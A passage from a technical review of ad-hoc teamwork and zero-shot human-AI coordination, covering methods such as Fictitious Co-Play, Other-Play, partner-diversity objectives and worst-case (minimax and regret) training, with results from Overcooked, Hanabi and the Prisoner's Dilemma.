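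The clearest result comes from the Distant Tomato kitchen, where onion soup is quicker to make. With a scripted partner that only ever puts tomatoes in the pot, the HSP agent scored 278, while agents trained with three kinds of unbiased pool scored between 16 and 23. With partners trained to imitate human play, in three kitchens without tomatoes, the HSP agent did slightly better than the best of the other agents in one kitchen and about as well in the other two. Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, then played with the agents. When told to aim for a high score, they did about equally well with every agent in the two simplest kitchens and significantly better with HSP in Counter Circuit. In a kitchen with three pots, they scored 383 with HSP and at most 324 with the others, largely because the HSP agent used the middle pot. In Distant Tomato, only the HSP agent ever added a tomato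 to a pot that already held tomatoes, and people who preferred onions were no worse off with it as a partner.

These results support the objection to assuming a single known reward, and show that a designer can address it without recording anybody. However, somebody has to think of the events, and a list without tomatoes would have produced no partners who cook with them. The representation result also covers only partners with fixed habits, not people who adjust to the agent.

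### Inferring what a partner can do

A person may leave the heavy box to the robot because they prefer to, or because they cannot lift it. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, argue that it is worth learning what a partner can do because this stays the same in the next task. They describe a partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities. After each task, the agent draws many possible lists, plans how a team with those capabilities would have done the task, and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the estimate was almost perfect after five tasks.

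The method did badly with people. Fifteen participants played 225 games of a simplified Overcooked in which they lacked some of ten capabilities. The agent compared each game with one optimal plan for each list of capabilities a partner might have. People seldom followed the optimal plan, so the agent rejected nearly every list, including correct ones. Its error rates for three kinds of restriction were 0.49, 0.75 and 0.46. Comparing each game with up to 50 different plans reduced them to 0.29, 0.39 and 0.27. This is a large improvement, but the initial error rates were high. For one group of partners, who could not handle any of the three vegetables, an agent that assumed they could do everything would have been wrong about only three of the ten capabilities.

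Tisnikar and colleagues also found that an agent that knows its partner's capabilities avoids assigning impossible jobs but still cannot tell which of several good plans the partner will follow. In simulated Overcooked, better capability estimates hardly reduced disagreements between agent and partner for two of the three partner types. A theory of choice therefore needs to cover both what people can do and what they prefer, and the researchers propose estimating the two together.

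All these methods rely on seeing what the partner does, which a robot in another room cannot. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2022), in *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks*, showed that an agent can infer the task and the teammates from its own observations. If $p_t(k)$ is its belief in the *k*-th combination of task and teammates, the update is

$$p_{t+1}(k) \propto p_t(k)\,\Pr(o^i_{t+1} \mid h^i_t, a^i_t, k),$$

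so a combination gains weight when it makes the agent's latest observation likely. Their agent needs a full model of every combination to calculate these probabilities, which is practical only in small environments. Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *RecBayes*, replace the models with a recurrent network that learns to recognise teams from partial observations, and report success in environments with up to a million states. The network still chooses from a set of known teams and tasks.

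The last option is to drop the explicit beliefs and have a large sequence model infer the partner's behaviour from the history, as Laidlaw and Dragan's transformer does for prediction. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested two such methods for choosing actions, both of which had adapted well in single-agent tasks. Each partner kept a fixed policy over many games of OvercookedV2, so the agents could have learned it. The agents often scored below random play, and their scores did not rise as the games went on. OvercookedV2 penalises wrong deliveries, which may explain how a purposeful agent can do worse than a random one, but not why the scores failed to improve. Longer histories and access to the partner's actions did not solve the problem. The training partners had learned their behaviour by reinforcement,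 while the unfamiliar test partners followed hand-written rules, so these agents too faced types missing from their experience.

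## Training without human data: generated partners and limits on conventions

A designer who has no recordings of human behaviour and does not want to rely on a theory of human choice can train artificial partners with reinforcement learning, which needs only the task's reward and can produce any number of them. If the partners are varied enough, a real person may resemble one of them. Alternatively, the designer can focus less on modelling the partner and instead prevent the agent from depending on conventions that a stranger could not guess.

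### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, built such a pool using a method they called Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). They trained 32 agents by self-play in a version of Overcooked, changing only the random seed between runs so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They kept three copies of each agent, saved before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end. The early copies stand in for beginners and require no extra training. A new agent then practised with all 96 partners, drawn with equal probability. These partners had stopped learning, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

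FCP agents did much worse without the early copies in their training pool. With a partner trained to imitate human play, they delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game after training with the full pool, but only 4.7 when the pool contained only fully trained agents. With an untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Also varying the network designs of the partners in the full pool did not improve the results.

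In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a range of agents. Teams with FCP delivered more soups than teams with self-play agents, with agents trained together in a population, or with a best response to a human clone ($p<0.001$ in each comparison). People also preferred FCP to all three. FCP agents used the two cooking pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved.

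FCP's win over the human clone calls for some caution, because the clone learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen. In the later study by Liang and colleagues, people scored about twice as much with a best response to a clone as with FCP, in both kitchens. Strouse and colleagues themselves warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool, and that choosing the pool by hand introduces the researchers' biases.

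### Rewarding partners for being different

A new random seed does not guarantee new behaviour, so later methods reward variety directly. The Maximum Entropy Population method (MEP) trains *n* partners at once. Yan, Guo and colleagues, in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, write out its objective, which in the notation used here is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi_k,\pi_k)}\Big[\sum_t r_t+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}\big(m(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],\qquad m(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi_k(a\mid s).$$

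Each partner earns the task reward in self-play, plus a bonus for the entropy (unpredictability) of the pool's average policy *m*. The bonus splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{H}(m)=\frac1n\sum_k\mathcal{H}(\pi_k)+\frac1n\sum_k\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,m).$$

The pool can therefore earn the bonus in two ways: each partner can act unpredictably, or the partners can differ from one another. If half the partners always use the left pot and half always use the right, the bonus is exactly the same as if every partner chose by coin toss at every visit, although only the first pool contains habits for an agent to discover. The training objective thus has the same problem as averaging people into one memoryless policy. The task reward distinguishes the two pools only if switching between pots reduces the amount of soup made.

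Two partners may also differ in ways that make no difference to the agent. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* proposes a method known as BRDiv, which looks for teammates that need different responses. It trains each teammate $\rho_k$ along with an intended partner $\sigma_k$, and in simplified form maximises

$$\sum_k J(\sigma_k,\rho_k)-\lambda\sum_{k\neq l}J(\sigma_l,\rho_k).$$

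Each generated teammate should do well with its own partner and badly with the other teammates' partners. CoMeDi follows the same principle but adds conventions to the pool one at a time, choosing each to score high in self-play and low when paired with the conventions already found.

A generated partner can easily score badly with strangers by detecting them and then refusing to cooperate. For example, it might block the pot unless its teammate first steps left twice. Such a saboteur looks very diverse by this measure, but the agent learns nothing about people from playing with it. CoMeDi addresses this with mixed play. It starts some training games from situations that arise when a partner and a stranger play together, then rewards the partner for finishing the game well with a copy of itself. An unfamiliar situation is then no longer a reliable sign of a stranger, so sabotaging the game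 can lower the partner's own reward.

### Minimum coverage sets

If only the agent's response matters, the designer can look for the smallest set of training partners that is enough. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) defines a coverage set as a set of agent policies that includes at least one best response to every possible teammate. A coverage set is minimum if removing any policy would leave some teammate without a best response. The designer then needs only one training partner for each policy in the minimum set.

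In a single round of the two-object game, the team scores if the players pick different objects. There are infinitely many possible partners, one for each probability $p$ of picking A. The best response is B if $p$ is above one half and A if it is below, so the minimum coverage set contains only "pick A" and "pick B". Once an agent has learned to pick B from a partner with $p = 0.9$, a partner with $p = 0.7$ teaches it no new response. A pool of a thousand different partners, all with $p$ above one half, would not teach the agent to pick A.

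Rahman and colleagues show that penalising cross-play can miss members of this set. Take a pool that already contains one teammate. Candidate X earns 10 with its own partner and 9 with the existing teammate's partner. Candidate Y is a saboteur, earning 8 with its own partner and 0 with the other. With $\lambda=1$, and counting only these pairings, X adds $10-9=1$ to the objective and Y adds 8, so the saboteur gets the place. The researchers' own method, L-BRDiv, replaces the penalty with constraints. For every $k\neq l$,

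$$J(\sigma_l,\rho_k)+\tau\le J(\sigma_k,\rho_k)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\sigma_k,\rho_l)+\tau\le J(\sigma_k,\rho_k).$$

Mismatched pairs must do worse by at least a small margin $\tau$, but a larger gap earns no extra reward. Both candidates can meet this requirement, so X wins because 10 is more than 8. Rahman and colleagues report more robust agents than earlier methods produced across a range of two-player problems.

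The argument that extra partners are redundant holds only if the agent can accurately tell which kind of partner it has. Real agents have to learn to do this, and the extra partners help them learn it. Suppose an agent scores by picking the option its partner doesn't, and it trains over many rounds with partners who always pick A and partners who always pick B. After the first round, it can score perfectly by picking the opposite of the partner's last pick. With a person who picks A 80% of the time, this rule succeeds only when the person repeats a pick, which happens in $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of rounds. Always picking B would succeed in 80%. Training with a few inconsistent A-pickers would have taught the agent not to overreact to a single pick, even though the best response to them, always picking B, was already in the set.

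### Partners created during training

Large pools are slow to train. Yan and colleagues report that MEP could take over 15 hours per kitchen on one graphics card, while self-play took less than one. Their method, E3T, has no pool. The partner is a copy of the agent's current policy $\pi^i$, mixed with a policy $\pi_r$ that acts at random:

$$\pi^j=\varepsilon\,\pi_r+(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi^i .$$

The partner gets its skill from the copy and its variety from the random part. But the designer has to choose $\varepsilon$, and the published settings ranged from 0.5 in most kitchens to 0 in Forced Coordination, which is plain self-play.

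Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, remove that choice. Their method, UPD, draws a new $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 for each candidate partner. It also gives some candidates a lasting preference for certain actions, such as moving left or standing still. Each candidate plays ten games with the agent, and the program keeps the candidates whose returns vary most. If a game can only succeed or fail, and succeeds with probability *p*, the variance is $p(1-p)$. This is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds with a partner, and greatest when it succeeds half the time. The agent therefore trains with partners it succeeds with only some of the time, and the program selects new ones as the agent improves.

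The table shows average returns across the five standard kitchens with unfamiliar artificial partners, which ranged from trained agents to agents that acted at random or did nothing.

| Training method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Self-play | 40.4 |
| FCP | 45.2 |
| MEP | 67.8 |
| E3T | 76.8 |
| UPD without action preferences | 85.6 |
| UPD without selection | 90.0 |
| UPD | 94.4 |

Most of the improvement over E3T remains when candidate partners are used without selection. Selection adds 4.4 points, which is small compared with the standard deviations of 8 and 11, so a wide range of partners seems to matter more than the rule for choosing among them.

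That may be fortunate, since variance is an imperfect guide to what an agent can still learn. In one round of the two-object game, if the partner chooses by coin toss, the agent succeeds half the time whatever it does, so the variance is at its maximum even though there is nothing to learn. An agent that always picks B fails every time with a partner who also always picks B, so the variance is zero, even though the agent could succeed every time by switching to A. Ruhdorfer and colleagues tried three other scoring rules in Overcooked and none did better, so such cases may be uncommon there.

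Twelve people then played 144 games in three kitchens, 36 with each of four agents. UPD earned significantly higher returns than self-play, MEP and E3T, and people generally rated it as more adaptive, more human-like and less frustrating. Each person played with every agent in every kitchen, which makes the comparison fairly sensitive for its size, but twelve people aged 26 to 34 are a narrow sample. Ruhdorfer and colleagues added a foraging game in the version they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, and again reported that UPD got the best results with people.

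UPD mainly varies how competent a partner is and which individual actions it favours. Ruhdorfer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest richer ways to generate partners. A partner made from the agent's own policy plus noise has no plan that the agent lacks, so a partner that insists on cooking with tomatoes is unlikely to appear unless the agent already uses them.

### Partners written from descriptions

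A designer can also use a language model to generate ways that players might behave. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) have a model write many short descriptions of ways to play, such as a cook who only carries onions to the pot, and then pick out the most realistic and specific ones. A model then turns each description into a Python program that plays the game. Another model checks whether the program's play matches its description, and the program goes back for revision if it does not. The language model comes up with the ways to play, whereas in the hidden-reward method of Yu and colleagues, somebody had to think of including tomatoes.

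An agent trained with these partners had the highest average reward in all four test environments when paired with scripted partners it had not trained with. In Overcooked, it split its work almost evenly among loading onions, starting the pot, collecting soup and serving, while loading onions made up 68% of the jobs a CoMeDi agent completed. With the worst of the test partners, the average reward was 31.2 for PopGen, 11.2 for CoMeDi and 0 for FCP. But the PopGen figure has a standard deviation of 44.6 over five training runs, so a single run could easily produce a bad agent.

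The test partners were programs too, and no people took part. Teiletche and colleagues specified the partners without a language model and kept them hidden from it, but scripts written by researchers may still resemble scripts written from descriptions more than they resemble people. Jing and colleagues' agents did badly when they moved from partners trained by reinforcement learning to scripted ones, a change that PopGen's agents never faced. The method uses no recordings of the game, but it still uses human data, because the language model learned what a plausible cook does from human writing. That could be an advantage if what people write about cooking resembles how they play.

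### The weights in a generated pool

Drawing FCP's partners with equal probability is a choice of *D* that describes a population in which one person in three has learned nothing about the game. MEP and PopGen more often draw partners with whom the agent does badly, UPD chooses partners by variance, and Wang and colleagues generate partners with whom the agent has high regret. These rules help the agent learn, but none measures how common a behaviour is among people.

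Defenders can answer that variety matters much more than the weights, as it did in the two-object game when episodes were long. A designer who cannot know *D* should therefore include every behaviour that might occur and let the agent work out which one it has met. FCP's results with people are evidence for this, since it beat agents trained with more realistic-looking partners even though an unrealistically large share of its own were beginners.

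But this defence only works if the agent adapts. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) shows how adaptation can fail. In its example, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong. Either can opt out of a round for 0. Bob learns the number after each round, so over 16 rounds he could work out which of the 24 possible one-to-one codes Alice uses. When the researchers trained one Bob with more and more Alices, he did not learn to do this well and instead settled on a fixed compromise that worked passably with many of them.

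The weights matter a great deal for such an agent, because the most common partners in a generated pool could be rare among people. Ni and colleagues instead group partners who work well together, train a specialist for each group, and select a specialist during play by inferring the partner's intentions. In Overcooked, this method beat a single best response, and its lead grew with the size of the pool. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, also stress the importance of the training distribution, and let an adversary choose it.

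### Other-Play

Covering every convention does not work when there are very many of them and too little time to find out which one the partner follows, as in the lever game, which allows only one pull. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, instead stops an agent from relying on any choice that an independent designer might have made differently.

The method needs a list $\Phi$ of the task's symmetries. A symmetry $\phi$ is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the transition probabilities, the observation probabilities and the rewards unchanged. Swapping red and blue throughout a game of Hanabi is a symmetry, because the rules treat all colours alike. So is any reshuffling of the nine levers worth 1, but no symmetry can exchange one of them with the lever worth 0.9. Let $\phi(\pi)$ be the policy that behaves like $\pi$ under the new labels. Other-Play then maximises

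$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where every symmetry is equally likely. In effect, *D* consists of all the relabelled versions of the agent's own training partner, so it changes as the agent learns.

Suppose both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability *p* and one of the others with probability $1-p$. After a random relabelling, the partner's choice among the nine is equally likely to be any of them, and the objective is

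$$0.9\,p^2+\tfrac{1}{9}(1-p)^2 .$$

This is 0.11 at $p=0$ and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at $p=1$, so Other-Play always chooses the lever that self-play never chooses.

Relabelling one player at random is equivalent to relabelling each independently, because applying the same symmetry to both players changes nothing. It is as if two designers had each broken every tie by coin toss. Hu and colleagues use this equivalence to argue that if one designer adopts Other-Play, the other can do no better than adopt it too.

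In Hanabi, the program shuffles the colours separately for each player before every training game. This raised the average cross-play score of the basic method from 2.52 to 15.32. When agents also learned to predict which cards are playable, shuffling raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07, with almost no change in self-play. Some private codes survive, because shuffling doesn't disrupt a code that treats all colours alike. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

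Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play. Three wrong plays ended 45% of the Other-Play games and 85% of the self-play games. Each of the 20 decks was used once with each agent, by different people. Other-Play did better on 15 decks and tied on two ($p=0.004$).

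### Off-belief learning

In 2021, Hengyuan Hu and others introduced off-belief learning, another way to prevent private codes. As *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes it, the method starts from a reference policy $\pi_0$. The agent then learns a new policy $\pi_1$, assuming that $\pi_0$ chose all past actions and $\pi_1$ will choose all future ones.

The guessing game with the cat, the dog and the light shows the effect. If $\pi_0$ acts at random, it switches on the light equally often for either animal, and a player who sees the light should believe

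$$\Pr(\text{cat}\mid\text{light})=\frac{\tfrac12\,\pi_0(\text{light}\mid\text{cat})}{\tfrac12\,\pi_0(\text{light}\mid\text{cat})+\tfrac12\,\pi_0(\text{light}\mid\text{dog})}=\frac12 .$$

The light therefore cannot acquire a secret meaning during training, and the first player learns to remove the wall instead. A player in Hanabi can still learn from a hint which cards are red, because that information comes from the rules and not from the hinter's habits. The designer can repeat the procedure with $\pi_1$ as the reference, which lets actions take on further meaning one step at a time. The new policy is unique for a given reference, so separate training runs should produce the same policy, and the designer does not need a list of symmetries.

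Good cross-play may not require a list of symmetries. The same paper reports that Forkel and others (2026) added an unusually large bonus for randomness to ordinary self-play and got the best cross-play scores in Hanabi among runs that differed only in their random seed.

### Ties that symmetry cannot break

Treutlein and colleagues formalised the problem behind Other-Play as label-free coordination, in which designers can agree on a learning algorithm but not on names for actions and observations. They found that Other-Play does not always solve this problem. In their two-stage lever game, two players choose between two equivalent levers, see each other's choice, and choose again. Both must pick at random in the first round. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Treutlein and colleagues show that both rules are optimal under the Other-Play objective, since neither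 depends on which lever is which.

If a match earns 1 and a mismatch loses 1, two players with the same rule average 0.5 over the game. A player who repeats a successful choice and one who switches after success average −0.5 together, because they fail in the second round whenever they succeeded in the first. Most people would probably repeat a choice that had just worked, but nothing in the symmetries of the game favours repeating over switching. Treutlein and colleagues proved that adding a suitable tie-breaking rule to Other-Play solves the formal problem. But an agreed tie-breaking rule is the kind of arbitrary convention that zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid, and they concluded that their formal problem does not capture the aims of zero-shot coordination.

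In some games, symmetry leaves players no convention to agree on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play* uses a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five, while each sees the colours and positions shuffled differently. Other-Play prevents habits such as "always pick red" but does not replace them, so players with no other signal match one time in five. People would look at a card and check where the other person was looking. The paper's method, MATE, imitates this by showing each agent a map of what its partner's network attended to a moment ago, and training it to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next. MATE had the highest cross-play scores in the card game, a foraging game and one kitchen of OvercookedV2.

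The signal arises during the game, so the players don't need to agree beforehand on which card to choose, but they do need to see each other's attention. Artificial agents can exchange attention maps directly, while a human partner would need something like an eye tracker. All of the paper's tests paired agents that had trained in the same way.

### Conventions from outside the game

People attach meaning to labels that symmetry arguments treat as meaningless. If ten levers are all worth 1 and are numbered 1 to 10, Other-Play ignores the numbers, so two of its agents match one time in ten. If half of all people pull lever 1 because it comes first, an agent that also pulls lever 1 earns 0.5 on average with them. When Hayler and colleagues tested language models on levers of equal value, they gave each player a different random numbering so that the players could not use the numbers to coordinate.

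Hu and colleagues acknowledge this by describing zero-shot coordination as the special case of tacit coordination in which the players share no context from outside the game. The members of the board game club did share such context and had not agreed on a learning rule, yet they scored far more with the Other-Play agent. This is probably because Other-Play removes codes that no person could have known, which doesn't require people to follow the reasoning behind the method. But Other-Play cannot supply the conventions that people bring with them, and these could still have improved play considerably, since 45% of the games ended in three wrong plays.

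In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) think it is unrealistic to avoid conventions with people, who settle on them through personal context and past interactions even when a neutral choice exists. Their method uses conventions and assumes that partners differ in how many they can follow. It first trains a pool of partners by self-play and groups those that cooperate successfully. It then trains a second set of partners, each able to adapt to only some of the pool's conventions. Finally, it trains an agent with both sets.

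This changes what the agent learns to try. Suppose a team earns 10 per round under one convention, 6 under another and 0 if the players follow different ones. The partner starts with the worse convention, and half of such partners can switch. An agent trained only with inflexible partners would defer and earn 6 per round. An agent that insists on the better convention earns nothing in the first round, but it then earns 10 per round with partners who switch and can fall back to 6 with the rest. Its average after the first round is 8, so insisting earns more on average than deferring in any game of more than four rounds. In tests with artificial partners who could follow several conventions, ConventionPlay was better than existing methods at finding the best one available.

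The designer must still decide how probable each convention is. Sriraman and colleagues point out that self-play finds some conventions far more often than others, for reasons unrelated to people, and in a related training procedure they correct for this by drawing every convention with equal probability. This is a reasonable guess for a designer who knows nothing else, but in Britain, where people drive on the left, it would lead the agent to expect half the oncoming drivers to keep to the right.

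## Guarding against the worst partner

Equal weights are only a guess about *D*, and an agent trained on a wrong guess may work badly with some people. Villin and colleagues therefore look for the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across all possible populations. This approach makes most sense when one very bad result matters more than many slightly better ones. Their example is a robot in an operating theatre that has to work with surgeons with different habits and levels of experience.

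### A guarantee for every population

Suppose the designer has a finite list $\Pi$ of possible partners but does not know how common each one is. An imaginary opponent, by convention called nature, chooses the proportions that make the agent's expected return as low as possible. The agent chooses the policy that does best under this treatment:

$$\max_{\pi^i}\;\min_{D\in\Delta(\Pi)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^j\sim D}\big[J(\pi^i,\pi^j)\big],$$

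where $\Delta(\Pi)$ contains every distribution over the list. Statisticians have long used worst-case priors of this kind. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to an agent that does not know its environment, and Villin and colleagues replace the unknown environment with an unknown partner.

In most games it helps to move second, after seeing the other player's choice. Here the order makes no difference:

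$$\max_{\pi^i}\min_{D}\,\mathbb{E}_D[J] \;=\; \min_{D}\max_{\pi^i}\,\mathbb{E}_D[J].$$

To see why, recall Kuhn's theorem: randomising during play is equivalent to drawing a deterministic policy *d* beforehand. If the task is finite, there are finitely many of these, so the agent's choice comes down to a set of probabilities $\varphi(d)$. The expected return is then

$$\sum_{d}\sum_{k}\varphi(d)\,D(k)\,J(d,\pi_k),$$

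which is the payoff in an ordinary two-player table game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers such games, and the common result of both orders is called the value of the game. The right-hand side of the equation describes an agent that knows *D* and lives in the population where it can earn least. An agent that knows nothing about *D* can therefore guarantee itself as much as a fully informed agent would earn in the least favourable population.

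Once the agent's policy is fixed, nature can minimize the agent's average earnings by putting the whole population on the partner with whom the agent earns least, because an average is never lower than its smallest term. A guarantee for every distribution over the listed partners is therefore the same as a guarantee for each partner. When nature has to choose a distribution without seeing the policy, it usually has to mix partners, because the agent could prepare perfectly for a single one.

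If the agent in the two-object game picks B first with probability *q* and then adapts, it earns $1+q$ with an A-picker and $2-q$ with a B-picker. The smaller of the two is highest at $q=\tfrac12$, where both are 1.5.

| First pick | With an A-picker | With a B-picker | Average if 70% are A-pickers | Average if 30% are A-pickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
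| Coin toss | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The worst population for the agent is an even split between the two types, where even an agent that knows the split earns only 1.5. The coin toss is what Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, call an equalising policy. They note that such a policy exists whenever the game has a value, and that it is optimal for some belief about the population. However, a policy that is optimal for some belief need not be equalising. For example, always starting with B is also optimal for the even split but earns only 1.0 with B-pickers. A designer who works out the worst population and trains a best response to it may therefore have no guarantee.

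This agent chooses the safe third object, C, more readily than an agent that maximises the average does. It takes C first even when C is worth 0.65, a value at which the average-maximising agent prefers B.

### Hopeless partners

If we add a person who drops everything, the team scores 0 with them whatever the agent does. Every policy then has a worst-case return of 0, so the criterion no longer separates good agents from bad ones. During training, nature would put all the weight on this person and the agent would learn nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues call such outcomes "absurd solutions".

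The usual remedy is to replace return with regret:

$$\min_{\pi^i}\;\max_{D\in\Delta(\Pi)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^j\sim D}\big[\mathrm{Regret}(\pi^i,\pi^j)\big].$$

No policy can score above 0 with the person who drops everything, so every policy has 0 regret with that person and nature gains nothing by choosing them. This game also has a value. *Regret-Based Multi-Agent Coordination with Uncertain Task Rewards* (2013) uses regret in a similar way to look for plans for first responders who do not know which beliefs about their tasks are right.

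Maximising return and minimising regret select the same agent when averaged over a known population, but they can select different agents in the worst case, as they did with the clumsy B-pickers. Suppose the list contains A-pickers, B-pickers and one A-picker who drops the object nine times in ten. The agent earns only $0.1(1+q)$ with the clumsy person, which is always the lowest of the three returns. To maximise it, the agent must always start with B. Compared with tossing a coin, this raises the clumsy person's return from 0.15 to 0.20 but lowers the B-pickers' return from 1.5 to 1.0. The regrets for A-pickers, B-pickers and the clumsy person are $1-q$, $q$ and $0.1(1-q)$ respectively. The clumsy person's regret is never the largest, so an agent that minimises the largest regret still tosses a coin.

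To use regret, the designer needs a best response to every partner, which may require a separate training run for each. Villin and colleagues therefore also use return, provided that at least two policies get different returns with every partner. This condition excludes the person who drops everything but not the one who drops nine objects in ten. It keeps training from stalling completely, but the agent can still end up catering to near-hopeless partners.

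Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, saw the problem in Overcooked. Their method, GOAT, trains an adversary to choose the latent code *z* for a generative model of partners like the one in GAMMA. When they rewarded the adversary for low returns, it mostly stayed in one region of codes, including some that produced a partner who stood still in a corner. Rewarding it for high regret instead made it move between regions during training, and the resulting agent performed better.

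### Three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Villin and colleagues first tested both criteria in a game small enough for exact calculation. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect in each of three rounds. Mutual cooperation earns each player 4 per round, and mutual defection earns each player 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent maximises its own payoff rather than a shared reward. Its possible partners are a copy of the agent and nine simple strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. The new partners in the table are 512 randomised variations on these nine strategies.

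| Agent trained for | Average, training partners | Lowest return | Largest regret | Average, new partners | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Highest average, equal weights | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |

With the training partners, each agent does best on the objective it was trained for, as expected when the calculations are exact. With new partners, the agent trained for worst-case return also has the highest average return, so the equal-weights agent had overfitted to the nine training strategies.

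The worst-case return agent's guarantee comes with a regret of 9. Training concentrated on a partner who always defects, so the agent rarely met cooperative partners and never learned how to respond to them. Villin and colleagues suggest that a better policy could reduce the largest regret while keeping the same worst-case return. That seems impossible as long as the list of partners includes a copy of the agent. To earn 3 from a partner who always defects, the agent must defect in every round as long as it has seen only defection. Two such agents therefore always defect against each other and earn 3 each, when they could have earned 12.

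### Cooking with difficult partners

The second test used a partially observable version of Overcooked with tomato soup and two kitchens. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners for the agent to practise with and ten more for testing. The partners differed in how much they cared about the other player's reward and how strongly they avoided losses. During training, the program alternated between improving the agent against the current mix of partners and shifting the mix towards partners with low returns or high regret. It also kept a 5% chance of drawing any partner at random, so that its estimates for the others stayed up to date.

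| Agent trained for | Average, training partners | Worst training partner | Average, test partners | Worst test partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case return | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 |
| Highest average, equal weights | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 |
| Self-play | 124.8 | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 |

The worst-case return agent beat the equal-weights agent with the test partners, both on average and in the worst case. It also had a higher average return with the training partners, which is what the equal-weights agent was trained to maximise. The equal-weights agent's training must therefore have ended well short of the optimum, and this probably explains some of its poor performance with the test partners.

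Villin and colleagues' explanation is that shifting the weight towards difficult partners works like a curriculum, because it makes the agent practise what it cannot yet do. In one kitchen, the equal-weights agent still earned almost nothing with at least one training partner when training ended. A longer run with equal weights might have closed part of the gap, so the experiment is good evidence for practising with difficult partners but weaker evidence for the worst-case objective itself.

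The regret agent did worse than the theory suggests. On a third set of partners, from an existing benchmark, its largest regret was 187, compared with 118 for the agent trained on return. Villin and colleagues suspect their estimates of the best responses were too rough.

### Generating partners the agent cannot yet handle

A fixed list of partners limits the guarantee to whoever is on it. ROTATE, the method of Wang and colleagues, has no fixed list and trains new partners to expose the agent's current weaknesses. It aims for

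$$\min_{\pi^i}\;\max_{\pi^j:\;J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi^j),\pi^j)\ge K}\;\mathrm{Regret}(\pi^i,\pi^j),$$

where the condition limits the search to competent partners.

The condition is necessary because a partner can cause high regret without being competent. In one of their examples, the partner chooses between X and Y. With X, the team earns 5 whatever the agent does. With Y, it earns 1 if the agent picks A and 0 if it picks B. An agent that picks A with probability *p* has a regret of 0 with X and $1-p$ with Y. A partner trained only to raise regret therefore plays Y, even though every agent earns less with Y than with X.

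To prevent this, Wang and colleagues add a bonus for the return $c$ that the partner reaches with its best response, so the partner maximises $\mathrm{Regret}+\lambda c$. In the example, X becomes the better choice when $\lambda$ exceeds one quarter.

They also prove how competent such a partner must be. Let $c_{\max}$ be the highest ceiling that any partner could have, and $r_{\min}$ the lowest return that any partner could inflict on the current agent. Regret is never negative, so the partner with the highest ceiling scores at least $\lambda c_{\max}$, and the partner that maximises the objective must do at least as well. Its regret is at most $c-r_{\min}$. So

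$$(c-r_{\min})+\lambda c\;\ge\;\lambda c_{\max},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad c\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda c_{\max}+r_{\min}}{\lambda+1}.$$

If $c_{\max}$ is 100 and $r_{\min}$ is 0, then $\lambda=4$ guarantees a ceiling of at least 80.

### Sabotage

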